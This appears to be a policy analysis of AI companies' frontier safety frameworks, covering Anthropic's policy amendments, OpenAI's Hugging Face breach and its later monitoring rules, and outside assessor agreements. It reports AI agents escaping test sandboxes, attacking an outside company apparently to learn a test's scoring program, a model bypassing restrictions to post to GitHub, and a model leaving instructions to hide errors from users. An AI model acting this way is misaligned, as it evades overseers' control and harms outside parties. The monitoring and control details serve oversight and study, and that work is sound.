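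Anthropic can make some changes without amending the policy. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation". The company's detailed safety goals are in a separate document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, and the policy sets no approval procedure for changing them. Anthropic promises only to try not to weaken goals simply because it can't meet them. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether those procedures worked.

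### Taking the tests out of the policy

Version 2.0, from October 2024, left more room for judgment than the first version. It dropped prespecified tests and the idea that the board should approve them in advance, because Anthropic's best tests were changing too often. Staff instead had to argue, using the best available evidence, that a model was still far enough from each threshold.

In its public log of updates, Anthropic (2026) lists four ways in which it had fallen short of the first version:

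- It finished a round of tests three days after the three-month limit.
- It replaced some placeholder tasks for testing autonomy without amending the policy, which the wording may have required.
- Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability.
- The tests in one field were not designed to establish the required safety margin.

Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, which seems right. A company shouldn't have to amend its policy to improve a test. But after missing a three-month deadline, Anthropic also extended it to six months, which it could do only because it sets its own deadlines.

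### Insiders and the May 2025 amendment

AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is a set of safeguards for models that could seriously help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. It consists of a deployment standard, which deals with misuse by customers, and a security standard, which deals with theft of the model.

Anthropic made two amendments as it approached this level. Version 2.1, of 31 March 2025, added a threshold for models that could help moderately resourced states develop weapons. It also dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time the company developed models at the level below. Anthropic thought this promise added complexity for no benefit, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

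Version 2.2, of 14 May, narrowed the security standard. Anthropic described the amendment in its log as a "minor revision" to a footnote. The earlier text had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", roughly meaning very skilled employees who work for a foreign government. The new text excluded any insider who was either sophisticated or state-compromised. Eight days after the amendment, Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4.

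The amendment removed certain attackers from the threat model but did not change the list of risks or the capability thresholds. This made the standard easier to meet and gave more discretion to the people who had to decide whether Anthropic had met it.

Anthropic's changelog gives a reason for each of the two dangers that could trigger the standard. For weapons, Anthropic was worried about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the safeguards on almost any request, was more likely to lead to this than theft. Few employees could steal a model, so they added little to the risk. For automated AI research, Anthropic was worried about a model sabotaging the company from inside, which does not require theft.

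The second reason is sound, but the first is weaker, because a single employee who stole the model and published it would give everyone a copy without safeguards, which is the outcome Anthropic feared. Having few capable employees makes a theft less likely but no less harmful. Anthropic also did not explain in the changelog why the change had to come that month. In its defence, stopping a skilled insider is extremely hard, and excluding insiders from the standard did not mean ignoring them. Anthropic's plans for ASL-3, published in October 2024, had included an insider-threat programme and simulated insider attacks, though it called the plans non-binding.

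The current policy addresses insiders again, but in a column of recommendations for the whole industry. It recommends that, once models can largely automate AI research, developers show that no malicious employee, including the chief executive, could use them to cause a catastrophe, even with full access. Anthropic does not commit to meeting these recommendations if other companies don't. Its own plan is to keep logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by staff and by models.

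### The end of the pause pledge

Version 2.0 kept a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that commitment, and the news site Transformer headlined its report "The end of voluntary pauses". Anthropic explained that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. It said that if one company paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

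The old pledge was less firm than it sounded. Under version 2.2, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another company developed a dangerous model without equivalent safeguards. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) object that such clauses tie a company's standards to what its competitors do, which could let standards slip across the industry. Version 3.0 made this exception the general approach.

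Under the current policy, competitors' behaviour creates a duty for Anthropic in three situations. In the description of these situations, "highly capable" means that a model crosses the policy's threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|
| It has, or will very soon have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
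| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument | Delay until its own protections are at least as good |
| One competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these covers a close race against a careless competitor, which is the case Anthropic gave as its reason for the rewrite. In such a race, Anthropic may go ahead if it explains why. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally make that decision, but the board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models make its own contribution to the danger relatively small. The rewrite therefore gave management discretion over when to stop, subject to a Trust veto when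 Anthropic relies heavily on that argument. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the reports have some value because Anthropic can use them to signal that the industry's risk is unacceptably high even when it proceeds.

Most importantly, the rewrite changed what happens after a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic argued that a company that stops alone may only hand its lead to others. This is a serious argument, but Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". Outsiders learn most from a promise when it becomes hard to keep, and Anthropic withdrew this one before then.

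The timing also gives reason for suspicion. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the old policy's main threshold for AI research. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to make a formal case about the danger from misaligned models. But Anthropic had already promised to write sabotage reports for its strongest new models without waiting for one to cross the threshold, and it published the report on Opus 4.6 on 10 February as well.

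Anthropic has since delayed training a model, though no rule required it to. In November 2026 it postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, according to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the delay, which was meant to give the company time to improve security and alignment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a general pause "infeasible and undesirable", though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe safe AI was impossible. The delay shows that a company can act cautiously after giving up a pledge, but Anthropic chose how long to wait and could have shortened the delay without breaking the policy.

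### Rewriting a threshold as models approach it

Anthropic has changed its threshold for AI research more often than any other threshold in the policy. It added the threshold in October 2024, split it in two in March 2025, rewrote it in version 3.0, and revised the wording again in April and July 2026.

A model now crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, as long as automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase and continuing the trend seems likely to bring even faster progress.

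Doubling the rate means fitting two years' progress into one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the efficiency, for a combined gain of 9×. Two such years bring 9 × 9 = 81×, so doubling the rate requires a gain of 81× in one year, not 18×. More generally, speeding up progress by a factor *r* gives a yearly gain of 9^*r*.

The July revision, in version 3.4, addressed a less obvious case, in which overall progress is steady or slowing but would have been far slower without AI tools. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold. It meant the threshold to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, and in this case the trend might just continue if other factors keep holding progress back. This reasoning is coherent, but the revision also removed one way of crossing the threshold just as Anthropic's models were getting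 close to it.

Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) later found it plausible that the company's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though it agreed that catastrophic risk from them was low. Anthropic's public report had put the acceleration below a factor of 2. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated 1.97 from figures in the private version. In Anthropic's example, that would mean a yearly gain of about 76×, compared with 81× at a factor of 2, a difference too small to measure reliably. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold.

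On 10 November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner, who quotes the filing, found no separate announcement. In a report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, published on 9 November, Anthropic had concluded with some uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true, because the threshold covers expected progress as well as existing models.

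Outsiders can't tell whether the July wording made a difference. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic had the right to redact METR's findings, and that it removed from a longer companion report most of the evidence METR found most informative. He also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read that report and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

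Anthropic must delay only in the first two situations in the table, so crossing a threshold does not by itself require a pause. Anthropic has planned safeguards for this stage, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished one of them, an internal system for finding jailbreaks, in October 2026, ahead of a January 2027 target. Anthropic must also get an outside review of any Risk Report that covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions.

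### No threshold for hacking

The policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. Version 3.4 has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and one for automated research. Version 3.1, which was in force when Claude Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, almost certainly had no cyber threshold either, because the changelog records none being added or removed between then and July.

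Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days if it starts using a model internally that poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Greater skill at hacking would not trigger this requirement. Anthropic can still discuss cyber risk in its Risk Reports, since the four thresholds set only a minimum, and it can restrict a model at any time. But because its policy has no formal level for cyber risk, Anthropic cannot announce that a model has reached one, as OpenAI did when it placed Astra at Critical.

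Version 3.4 was still in force in November, although Anthropic's models had by then broken into outside organisations' systems during tests. The company had revised its research threshold twice that year and its threshold for novel weapons once, so the amendment procedure clearly did not prevent it from adding a cyber threshold.

### Clauses at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Other companies' amendment clauses are looser. Stelling and colleagues quote Google DeepMind's phrase "may be updated if deemed necessary" as an example of language that leaves the company free to decide. Google DeepMind also does not name the bodies that review its changes.

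Meta's 2025 framework is more explicit about what might change. It lists "adding, removing, or updating catastrophic outcomes or threat scenarios" as possible changes, which covers both the risks and the threat models behind them. This makes clear that the list of risks can get shorter, but the framework treats removing a risk the same way as adding one. Anthropic's clause doesn't distinguish between the two either, but it has the advantage of specifying who must approve a change and requiring a public record.

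The record matters because companies can also drop commitments between a draft and a final text. xAI removed the specific capability thresholds in its draft framework from the final version of August 2025. Stelling and colleagues report that Grok 4, which xAI had released the month before, exceeded the draft's cyber capability thresholds.

### What twelve frameworks promise

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit, scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. On each criterion a company could score from 0%, for no mention, to 100%, for meeting the highest standard. A firm commitment scored higher than a phrase such as "we may consider".

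| Framework | Overall | Identifying risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | 34% | 26% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 12% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 16% | 20% |

Anthropic came first because of its governance. OpenAI would lead by about three points on the average of the other three groups of criteria. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could close much of the gap without new research.

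Companies scored worst on finding risks outside the existing list, with none above 10%. Amazon and G42, a technology company based in Abu Dhabi, suggested that adversarial testing might turn up new risks, and NVIDIA mentioned testing for "emerging risks", but none described a process for finding a new category. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% for explaining why they had left risks out.

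The study measures what companies write down, which may be better or worse than what they do. A company gets credit for having a threshold even if the threshold is far too high. The scores also depend on judgment, such as whether a passage deserves 25% or 50%, although the researchers published their reasoning for all 780. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped G42 write its framework, which came third with 24%. Other rankings differ, partly because they assess more than frameworks. AI Lab Watch, for example, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%.

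The scores also predate version 3.0. Anthropic had tied for the top score, 50%, on stopping development when safeguards fall short, and would probably score lower now. It might score higher on explaining its choice of risks, because each Risk Report must state how the company decides which threats to assess. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) explicitly claims, in its argument about misaligned models, that "Threat modeling is sufficient". This is close to the assumption that Barnett and Thiergart want developers to defend in public, and an outside reviewer can now challenge it. But the claim covers only one of the dangers on Anthropic's list, and doesn't commit anyone to look for dangers the list leaves out.

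## The Hugging Face breach: harm caused during testing

Anthropic's policy had no threshold for hacking when its models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. OpenAI's framework did have one, yet OpenAI had an accident of the same kind. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent is a model that acts through software tools, often for hours at a time, instead of only answering questions.)

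According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, both without their usual safeguards. The agents got out of the isolated test environment and reached a Hugging Face database that held the test's answers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, and said so publicly the next day.

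METR's brief independent investigation, published on 26 August, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked, more than to steal the answers. If METR is right, the attack was a by-product of the agents trying to do well on OpenAI's test.

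### Models at their most dangerous

Under version 2 of OpenAI's framework, from April 2025, testers try to get everything from a model that an attacker could. They use a version of the model that almost never refuses dangerous requests, at its highest settings and with the best available tools. A weaker set-up would underestimate the model, but with this one the model may be at its most dangerous during the test, before anyone has decided which safeguards it needs.

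A model at the High level for cybersecurity needed protection against misuse before external release, and protection against its own misbehaviour before "large-scale internal deployment". During development it needed only security controls, which deal mainly with intruders and dishonest staff. Stricter safeguards during development were compulsory only at the Critical level, so a High-level model could be tested without either protection.

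OpenAI's governance framework of May 2026 had the same emphasis. It applies to released models, and only "in some cases" to internal ones, where the risk is that a model gets around oversight. Its middle tier for loss of control describes a model that can reliably evade detection by a variety of methods. The agents in July did not need to evade detection, because nobody was monitoring them.

### What OpenAI had already written down

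OpenAI had identified this danger 15 months before the breach. In its 2025 entry on cybersecurity, it warned that a model with long-range autonomy that could also bypass "sandboxing or monitoring services" could undermine OpenAI's control of every other risk. (A sandbox is an isolated computing environment.) OpenAI's example of long-range autonomy was a cyberattack that no human directs.

But long-range autonomy was only a Research Category, because OpenAI thought the threat model was not yet mature. It had no threshold, so nobody had to determine when a model had enough autonomy for the warning to apply. The category's one requirement was a report on safeguards against misalignment for any model that reached the High or Critical level for a tracked risk. OpenAI postponed decisions about milestones for internal use until the category had matured.

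An appendix listed "trying to escape a container" as evidence that a model does not reliably follow instructions. Its suggested safeguards included limiting internet access, having other AI systems watch an agent's actions, and keeping logs that nobody could edit. OpenAI called all of these illustrative. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the attention to misaligned models in internal use. Its objection, which has held up well, was that OpenAI had not said how confident it must be that the safeguards worked, and that without this the document was not much of a commitment.

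### An escape in the spring

OpenAI also had a practical warning, described in its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July. Staff told an internal model, built to work alone for very long periods, to post the results of an experiment only on the company's internal Slack. Results for the public benchmark it was working on were meant to be posted on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, so the model got out of its sandbox and posted them there. Earlier models had given up when they met such a barrier.

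OpenAI's existing tests had not caught this behaviour. The company paused access to the model, built new tests from the failures, and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of a model's actions and can pause a session. It then restored limited access. Transformer calculates that at least ten weeks passed between the GitHub incident and its disclosure, so the incident happened no later than about 11 May.

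By 20 July the model had been back in limited use for several weeks, so OpenAI was probably monitoring its employees' use of one long-running model when its agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had fixed the problem at the stage where it noticed it, but had not extended the fix to the hacking test.

### Why nobody was watching

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said monitoring was not running because the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

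If this account is accurate, the arrangement was circular. The test was meant to find out how good the model was at hacking, but OpenAI had decided how closely to watch the test by guessing the result. A guess that was too low removed the protection when it was needed. Version 2 also relied on forecasts to decide whether to test a model partway through development.

OpenAI's new monitoring system also adds about 20% to the computing power used by the activity it monitors, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). That gives researchers a reason to leave it off whenever they expect a run to be harmless, whether or not computing demands played any part in July.

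OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity with its new monitoring switched on. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they got into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had built this monitoring after the incident and knew what kind of behaviour to look for, so the replay is bound to overstate the system's performance. But even a much slower monitor might have given staff time to stop the test.

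### New rules for training and internal use

OpenAI first paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that reached the internet, then assessed individual workloads before letting them resume. It also paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model's better attempts at tasks) for two weeks on models intended for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research and safety, said that work would wait for as long as it took to meet the new requirements (Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*).

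On 18 August OpenAI described its new monitoring rules. Software inspects a model's internal activity at every token (a small unit of text) and passes possible problems to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. If the alert suggests a serious security violation, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

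OpenAI's August rules covered all reinforcement learning and evaluations that used tools, for models "of Sol capability or higher". Sol was one of the models in the breach. This threshold is easy to apply, but it is based on the ability of a single model, and about 700 agents took part in the July attack. A large group of slightly weaker models might also be dangerous, and the rules would not cover it. Business Today reports that OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all frontier reinforcement learning and evaluations, and to employees' use of Codex, its coding tool.

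The rules were soon tested when a model in training got past its network restrictions and reached the live internet on 20 September. Monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report by IT之家. The incident is better evidence for the monitoring than the replay was, because nobody knew in advance what the model would do. But the isolation had failed again, even after two months of strengthening.

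OpenAI's account of 18 November covers research (including training and testing), internal deployment to employees, and external deployment. During research, when OpenAI is least sure that a model will behave as intended, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. As the model gains wider access, OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment and on controls in the surrounding system. OpenAI says the breach showed that it should not depend on sandboxes alone.

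| Stage | Main safeguards required by the April 2025 framework | Practice described by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training and testing | Security controls at the High level; further safeguards at Critical | No live internet access during training; monitoring of all frontier reinforcement learning and evaluations |
| Use by employees | Protection against a misaligned model in large-scale use, at the High level for cybersecurity | Safety review beforehand; monitoring wherever the model uses tools |
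| Public release | Protection against misuse, at the High level for biology or cybersecurity | Another safety review; monitoring in most settings |

OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the research systems, so it can find weaknesses before other models do. That exercise tests hacking ability, so it needs the same protection. If something goes wrong, a central control can stop further output from research workloads within 35 seconds of an order, IT之家 reports. OpenAI's first embedded outside assessors are also concentrating on training and internal use, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

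### Safety cases before training continues

In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities emerge as models improve.

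The idea of applying safety cases to development predates the breach. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. Still, the usual definition of a safety case concerns deployment in a given context, as in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026).

Training fits that definition awkwardly. An aircraft maker can describe the finished aircraft and where it will fly. But a training run changes the model, so an argument made at the start is about a model that does not exist yet. OpenAI's wording, "before continuing", may suggest repeating the argument as the run proceeds. The developer would then have to decide how much the model can change before the argument must be made again.

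The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the initial guidelines, under which developers should penalise models that exploit flaws in their training tasks, use partly trained models to look for holes in the sandbox, keep tamper-proof records of agents' actions, and automatically pause a run after a serious alert. The 2025 appendix had already listed agent monitoring, tamper-proof records and attacks on the company's own containment as examples of safeguards for models at the High level, so OpenAI has largely applied old ideas to an earlier stage.

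The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. Read literally, they also exclude separate tests of a trained model, such as the one in July. The August monitoring rules do cover such tests.

### A rewrite without a new version

When OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, it acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable, Infosecurity Magazine reported. Astra also gave OpenAI a reason to act, and the company said its changes were not solely a response to the breach, according to The Free Press Journal.

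In version 2, OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. It had also undertaken to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra's hacking ability. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that it paused any Astra work that did not meet its stricter security requirements. (Astra had no part in the Hugging Face breach.)

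Some Astra training and testing met those requirements. OpenAI placed the model at Critical on 1 September, before finishing the rewrite that it had expected to complete first. In effect, the August security requirements took the place of the missing Critical standard. They may well have been strict enough, but OpenAI set them when the model was already in development.

OpenAI appears not to have published a third version of the framework by the end of November 2026, so its leadership, which has the final say on changes, has apparently not approved one. OpenAI has instead described its new practices in blog posts. In the November post, it says only that its decisions about models "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the board's safety committee. Version 2, by contrast, required the advisory group to review the reports on every deployment the framework covered.

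Announcing the new requirements in a blog post let OpenAI change its practice within weeks, and speed was the right priority after a breach. But OpenAI can also drop a requirement announced this way without recording the change in the framework's change log. Until the new version of the framework appears, outsiders cannot easily tell which of these rules are permanent.

OpenAI and the Financial Times also disagree about whether the team behind the framework still exists. The newspaper reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI replied on 18 August: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI preparedness team* that the newspaper has not withdrawn its report, and admits that she should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing her own article.

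The two accounts differ less than they seem to. The Financial Times said that responsibility for subjects such as biology and cybersecurity had passed to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI's spokesperson similarly named research leaders for the framework's three tracked risks (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement), all reporting to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. The spokesperson named no leader for long-range autonomy, though the list may not have been complete. The breach combined hacking with autonomy, and when teams are organised by subject, a threat like that could easily end up being no team's responsibility.

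### Similar accidents at Anthropic and Meta

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. Anthropic either missed the earliest breach for about three months or noticed it and did not disclose it. Meta has also reported that its models reached real organisations during evaluations, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

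These companies had different frameworks. OpenAI's included a warning about sandboxes, Anthropic's had no threshold for hacking, and Meta's left out misalignment. All three had accidents anyway, which suggests the wording of a framework had little effect on how carefully staff ran tests. A shared practical cause seems more likely. To measure hacking ability, a company lowers a model's safeguards and gives it tools, and isolation that contained earlier models may not contain a more persistent one.

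A common cause does not excuse OpenAI, because it had already seen a model escape that spring. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California, which sued the company in November, alleges the breach was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". That number comes from one side of a lawsuit, and it would be a poor basis for comparing companies, because a company that searches its records thoroughly will find more incidents than one that doesn't.

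### A known threat that staff could overlook

The evidence points mostly to a failure to act on a threat that people at OpenAI had already imagined. OpenAI had written the warning, watched a model escape from a test, and built a monitor for one group of users. A failure of that kind would call for rules that leave less to staff judgment, whereas a better search for threats would be the remedy if nobody had imagined an escape.

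Parts of the threat model were missing, though. In 2025 OpenAI described a broken sandbox as a danger to its own ability to manage other risks. It did not mention hundreds of agents working together or a test that harms outsiders. It was also looking for far larger harms than this one. The breach was so far below the usual legal thresholds that, according to Mackenzie Arnold, a commentator quoted by Transformer, it would seemingly not count as a reportable incident under any of three state AI laws.

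Making long-range autonomy a Tracked Category would probably not have prevented the breach. OpenAI would have had to set a threshold and run more tests, but it would have run them under the same conditions, and most High-level safeguards would still have begun at deployment. A rule that every hacking test must be monitored, whatever the testers expect to find, would have been more useful. OpenAI now has something close to this for its frontier models. It could let outsiders check that the rule is being followed by publishing how many runs, if any, were not monitored and who allowed them.

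## OpenAI's embedded assessors: who sets the scope of an outside review

Outsiders can check how a company handles its unreleased models only if the company gives them access. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations whose staff will become "embedded assessors", outside evaluators who work on a developer's premises and in its systems under agreed terms. Apollo Research, METR and Transluce mainly study dangerous behaviour in AI models. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings.

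OpenAI has supported outside tests since GPT-4, usually by giving evaluators an early version of a model before release. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes this work as "open-ended" because the outside teams apply their own methods. But in most such tests, evaluators can use the model only through an external interface. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from September 2026, notes that the risks also depend on how a developer uses and governs its models internally. The November assessors will see much more of the company, though mostly to answer questions agreed beforehand. That fixed list makes it harder for them to "uncover failures we may not have anticipated", which is what OpenAI hopes they will do, as quoted by ITPro.

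### Four agreements on different terms

Each organisation has its own terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give theirs in some detail. METR's and Goodfire's terms are vaguer. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can dictate different terms to each assessor.

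| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Could models covertly work against their developer, and would safeguards detect it? | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and how well does its monitoring work? | How good are OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, and what do they cover? | What do a model's internal workings reveal during training? |
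| Duration | Four months | Unclear | Six weeks, from early December | Unclear |
| Access | Selected models, some unreleased; training data and rewards; monitoring systems | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one run | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; selected evaluations; many transcripts | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
| Who approves staff and interviews | OpenAI selects interviewees; Apollo can suggest them | Unclear | OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and, according to Mother Jones, the researchers it can consult | Unclear |
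| Who decides on more access | OpenAI, which can withhold material on agreed grounds | METR sets priorities, but only within agreed access | OpenAI | Unclear |
| What the assessor may publish | Two reports, which OpenAI can ask to redact | Unclear | One report, on released models only, which OpenAI can ask to redact | "Learnings and findings" |

METR has considerable freedom within the scope of its review. It will look for misbehaviour in the chosen training run, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed. It can decide what to investigate first and change its experiments as results come in. The largest run is a sensible place to start, because it probably involves one of OpenAI's most capable models. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July ran on two different models, and a study of one run may miss what happens when models from several runs work together.

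METR's agreement also looks less settled than the others. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI writes that it and METR "intend" to conduct two assessments and have "preliminarily agreed" on the second, which concerns monitoring.

Goodfire's work looks least like an outside review. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to fix problems in training. Mowshowitz thinks this resembles contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire declined. Goodfire may well make OpenAI's models safer, but its work is a poor check on what OpenAI claims about them.

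### Apollo's four claims

Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI to study subversion, Apollo's term for a model's attempts to undermine its own or its successors' alignment, or the mechanisms that keep either under control. OpenAI has already seen something like this, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. It found that GPT-5.6 Sol had begun, during training, to leave instructions telling future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

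Apollo will test four claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

Apollo Research will publish one report on training incentives and another on the remaining claims. To test the claim about training incentives, it can examine training data and the results of reinforcement learning runs, including the reward for each attempt and, where available, the model's written reasoning. For instance, it could look for attempts in which a model hid something and still earned a high reward. It can also query checkpoints, copies of the model saved partway through training, to find out when a behaviour first appeared. Apollo had already argued that tests of the finished model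 alone cannot adequately assess scheming.

The fourth claim matters most, because the evidence for the third depends on it. Suppose, for illustration, that a model attempts subversion in one internal session out of 10,000, and that Apollo checks 30,000 sessions. If every attempt is recognisable, Apollo has a 5% chance of finding none. If half are recognisable, the chance rises to 22%, and if one in ten is recognisable, it rises to 74%. Finding nothing would be good evidence in the first case but very weak evidence in the last.

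The third claim is also broader than the evidence Apollo will have. UA.News reports that Apollo's access covers only the agreed claims, specific models and specific periods, so a favourable result would apply only to those models in those periods. The four claims also do not cover every way a misaligned model could do damage. An agent could harm an outside company without contradicting any of them, as long as it stayed within its permissions and left its monitors alone.

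Even so, this format has an advantage over a general inspection because OpenAI has to let outside experts test specific statements that could turn out to be false. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to require something similar. Apollo will also report any statement it can't assess.

The rules on interviews are stricter. OpenAI decides which employees Apollo can talk to. If anyone else approaches an assessor, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee with a serious worry would have to assume that management would hear about the conversation, which is likely to discourage the people Apollo would most want to meet.

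Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule is easier to defend because it keeps misunderstandings and gossip out of the report, and it can turn a casual remark into a statement the company is responsible for. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

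### Transluce's review of OpenAI's own tests

While many outside evaluators test models, Transluce will review OpenAI's tests, including their scope. It will examine how well the tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored. Transluce may therefore conclude that the tests have the wrong scope.

OpenAI has limited what the assessors will see, however. Transluce will review "select" alignment evaluations that OpenAI applies in the later stages of training. If none of them tests for a certain kind of deception, Transluce may not be able to tell whether OpenAI never wrote such a test or left it out of the selection. It can ask OpenAI, and it will also have the company's safety case documents and many transcripts from earlier training and tests. But the review covers only alignment. Transluce could conclude that OpenAI tests poorly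 for manipulative models, but it has no mandate to consider whether OpenAI's framework should again cover people misusing models to persuade others.

Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI will provide computing power, devices and a workspace. OpenAI must approve each team member and can screen them for security problems, confidentiality problems and conflicts of interest. These are ordinary grounds for a company that gives outsiders access to its systems, though much depends on how OpenAI applies them to a researcher who has criticised it.

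Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI will receive it in advance and can request redactions of intellectual property "and other non-public information". The second category covers most of what an assessor learns on site. Transluce can tell readers if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, but it may not be able to show them the evidence.

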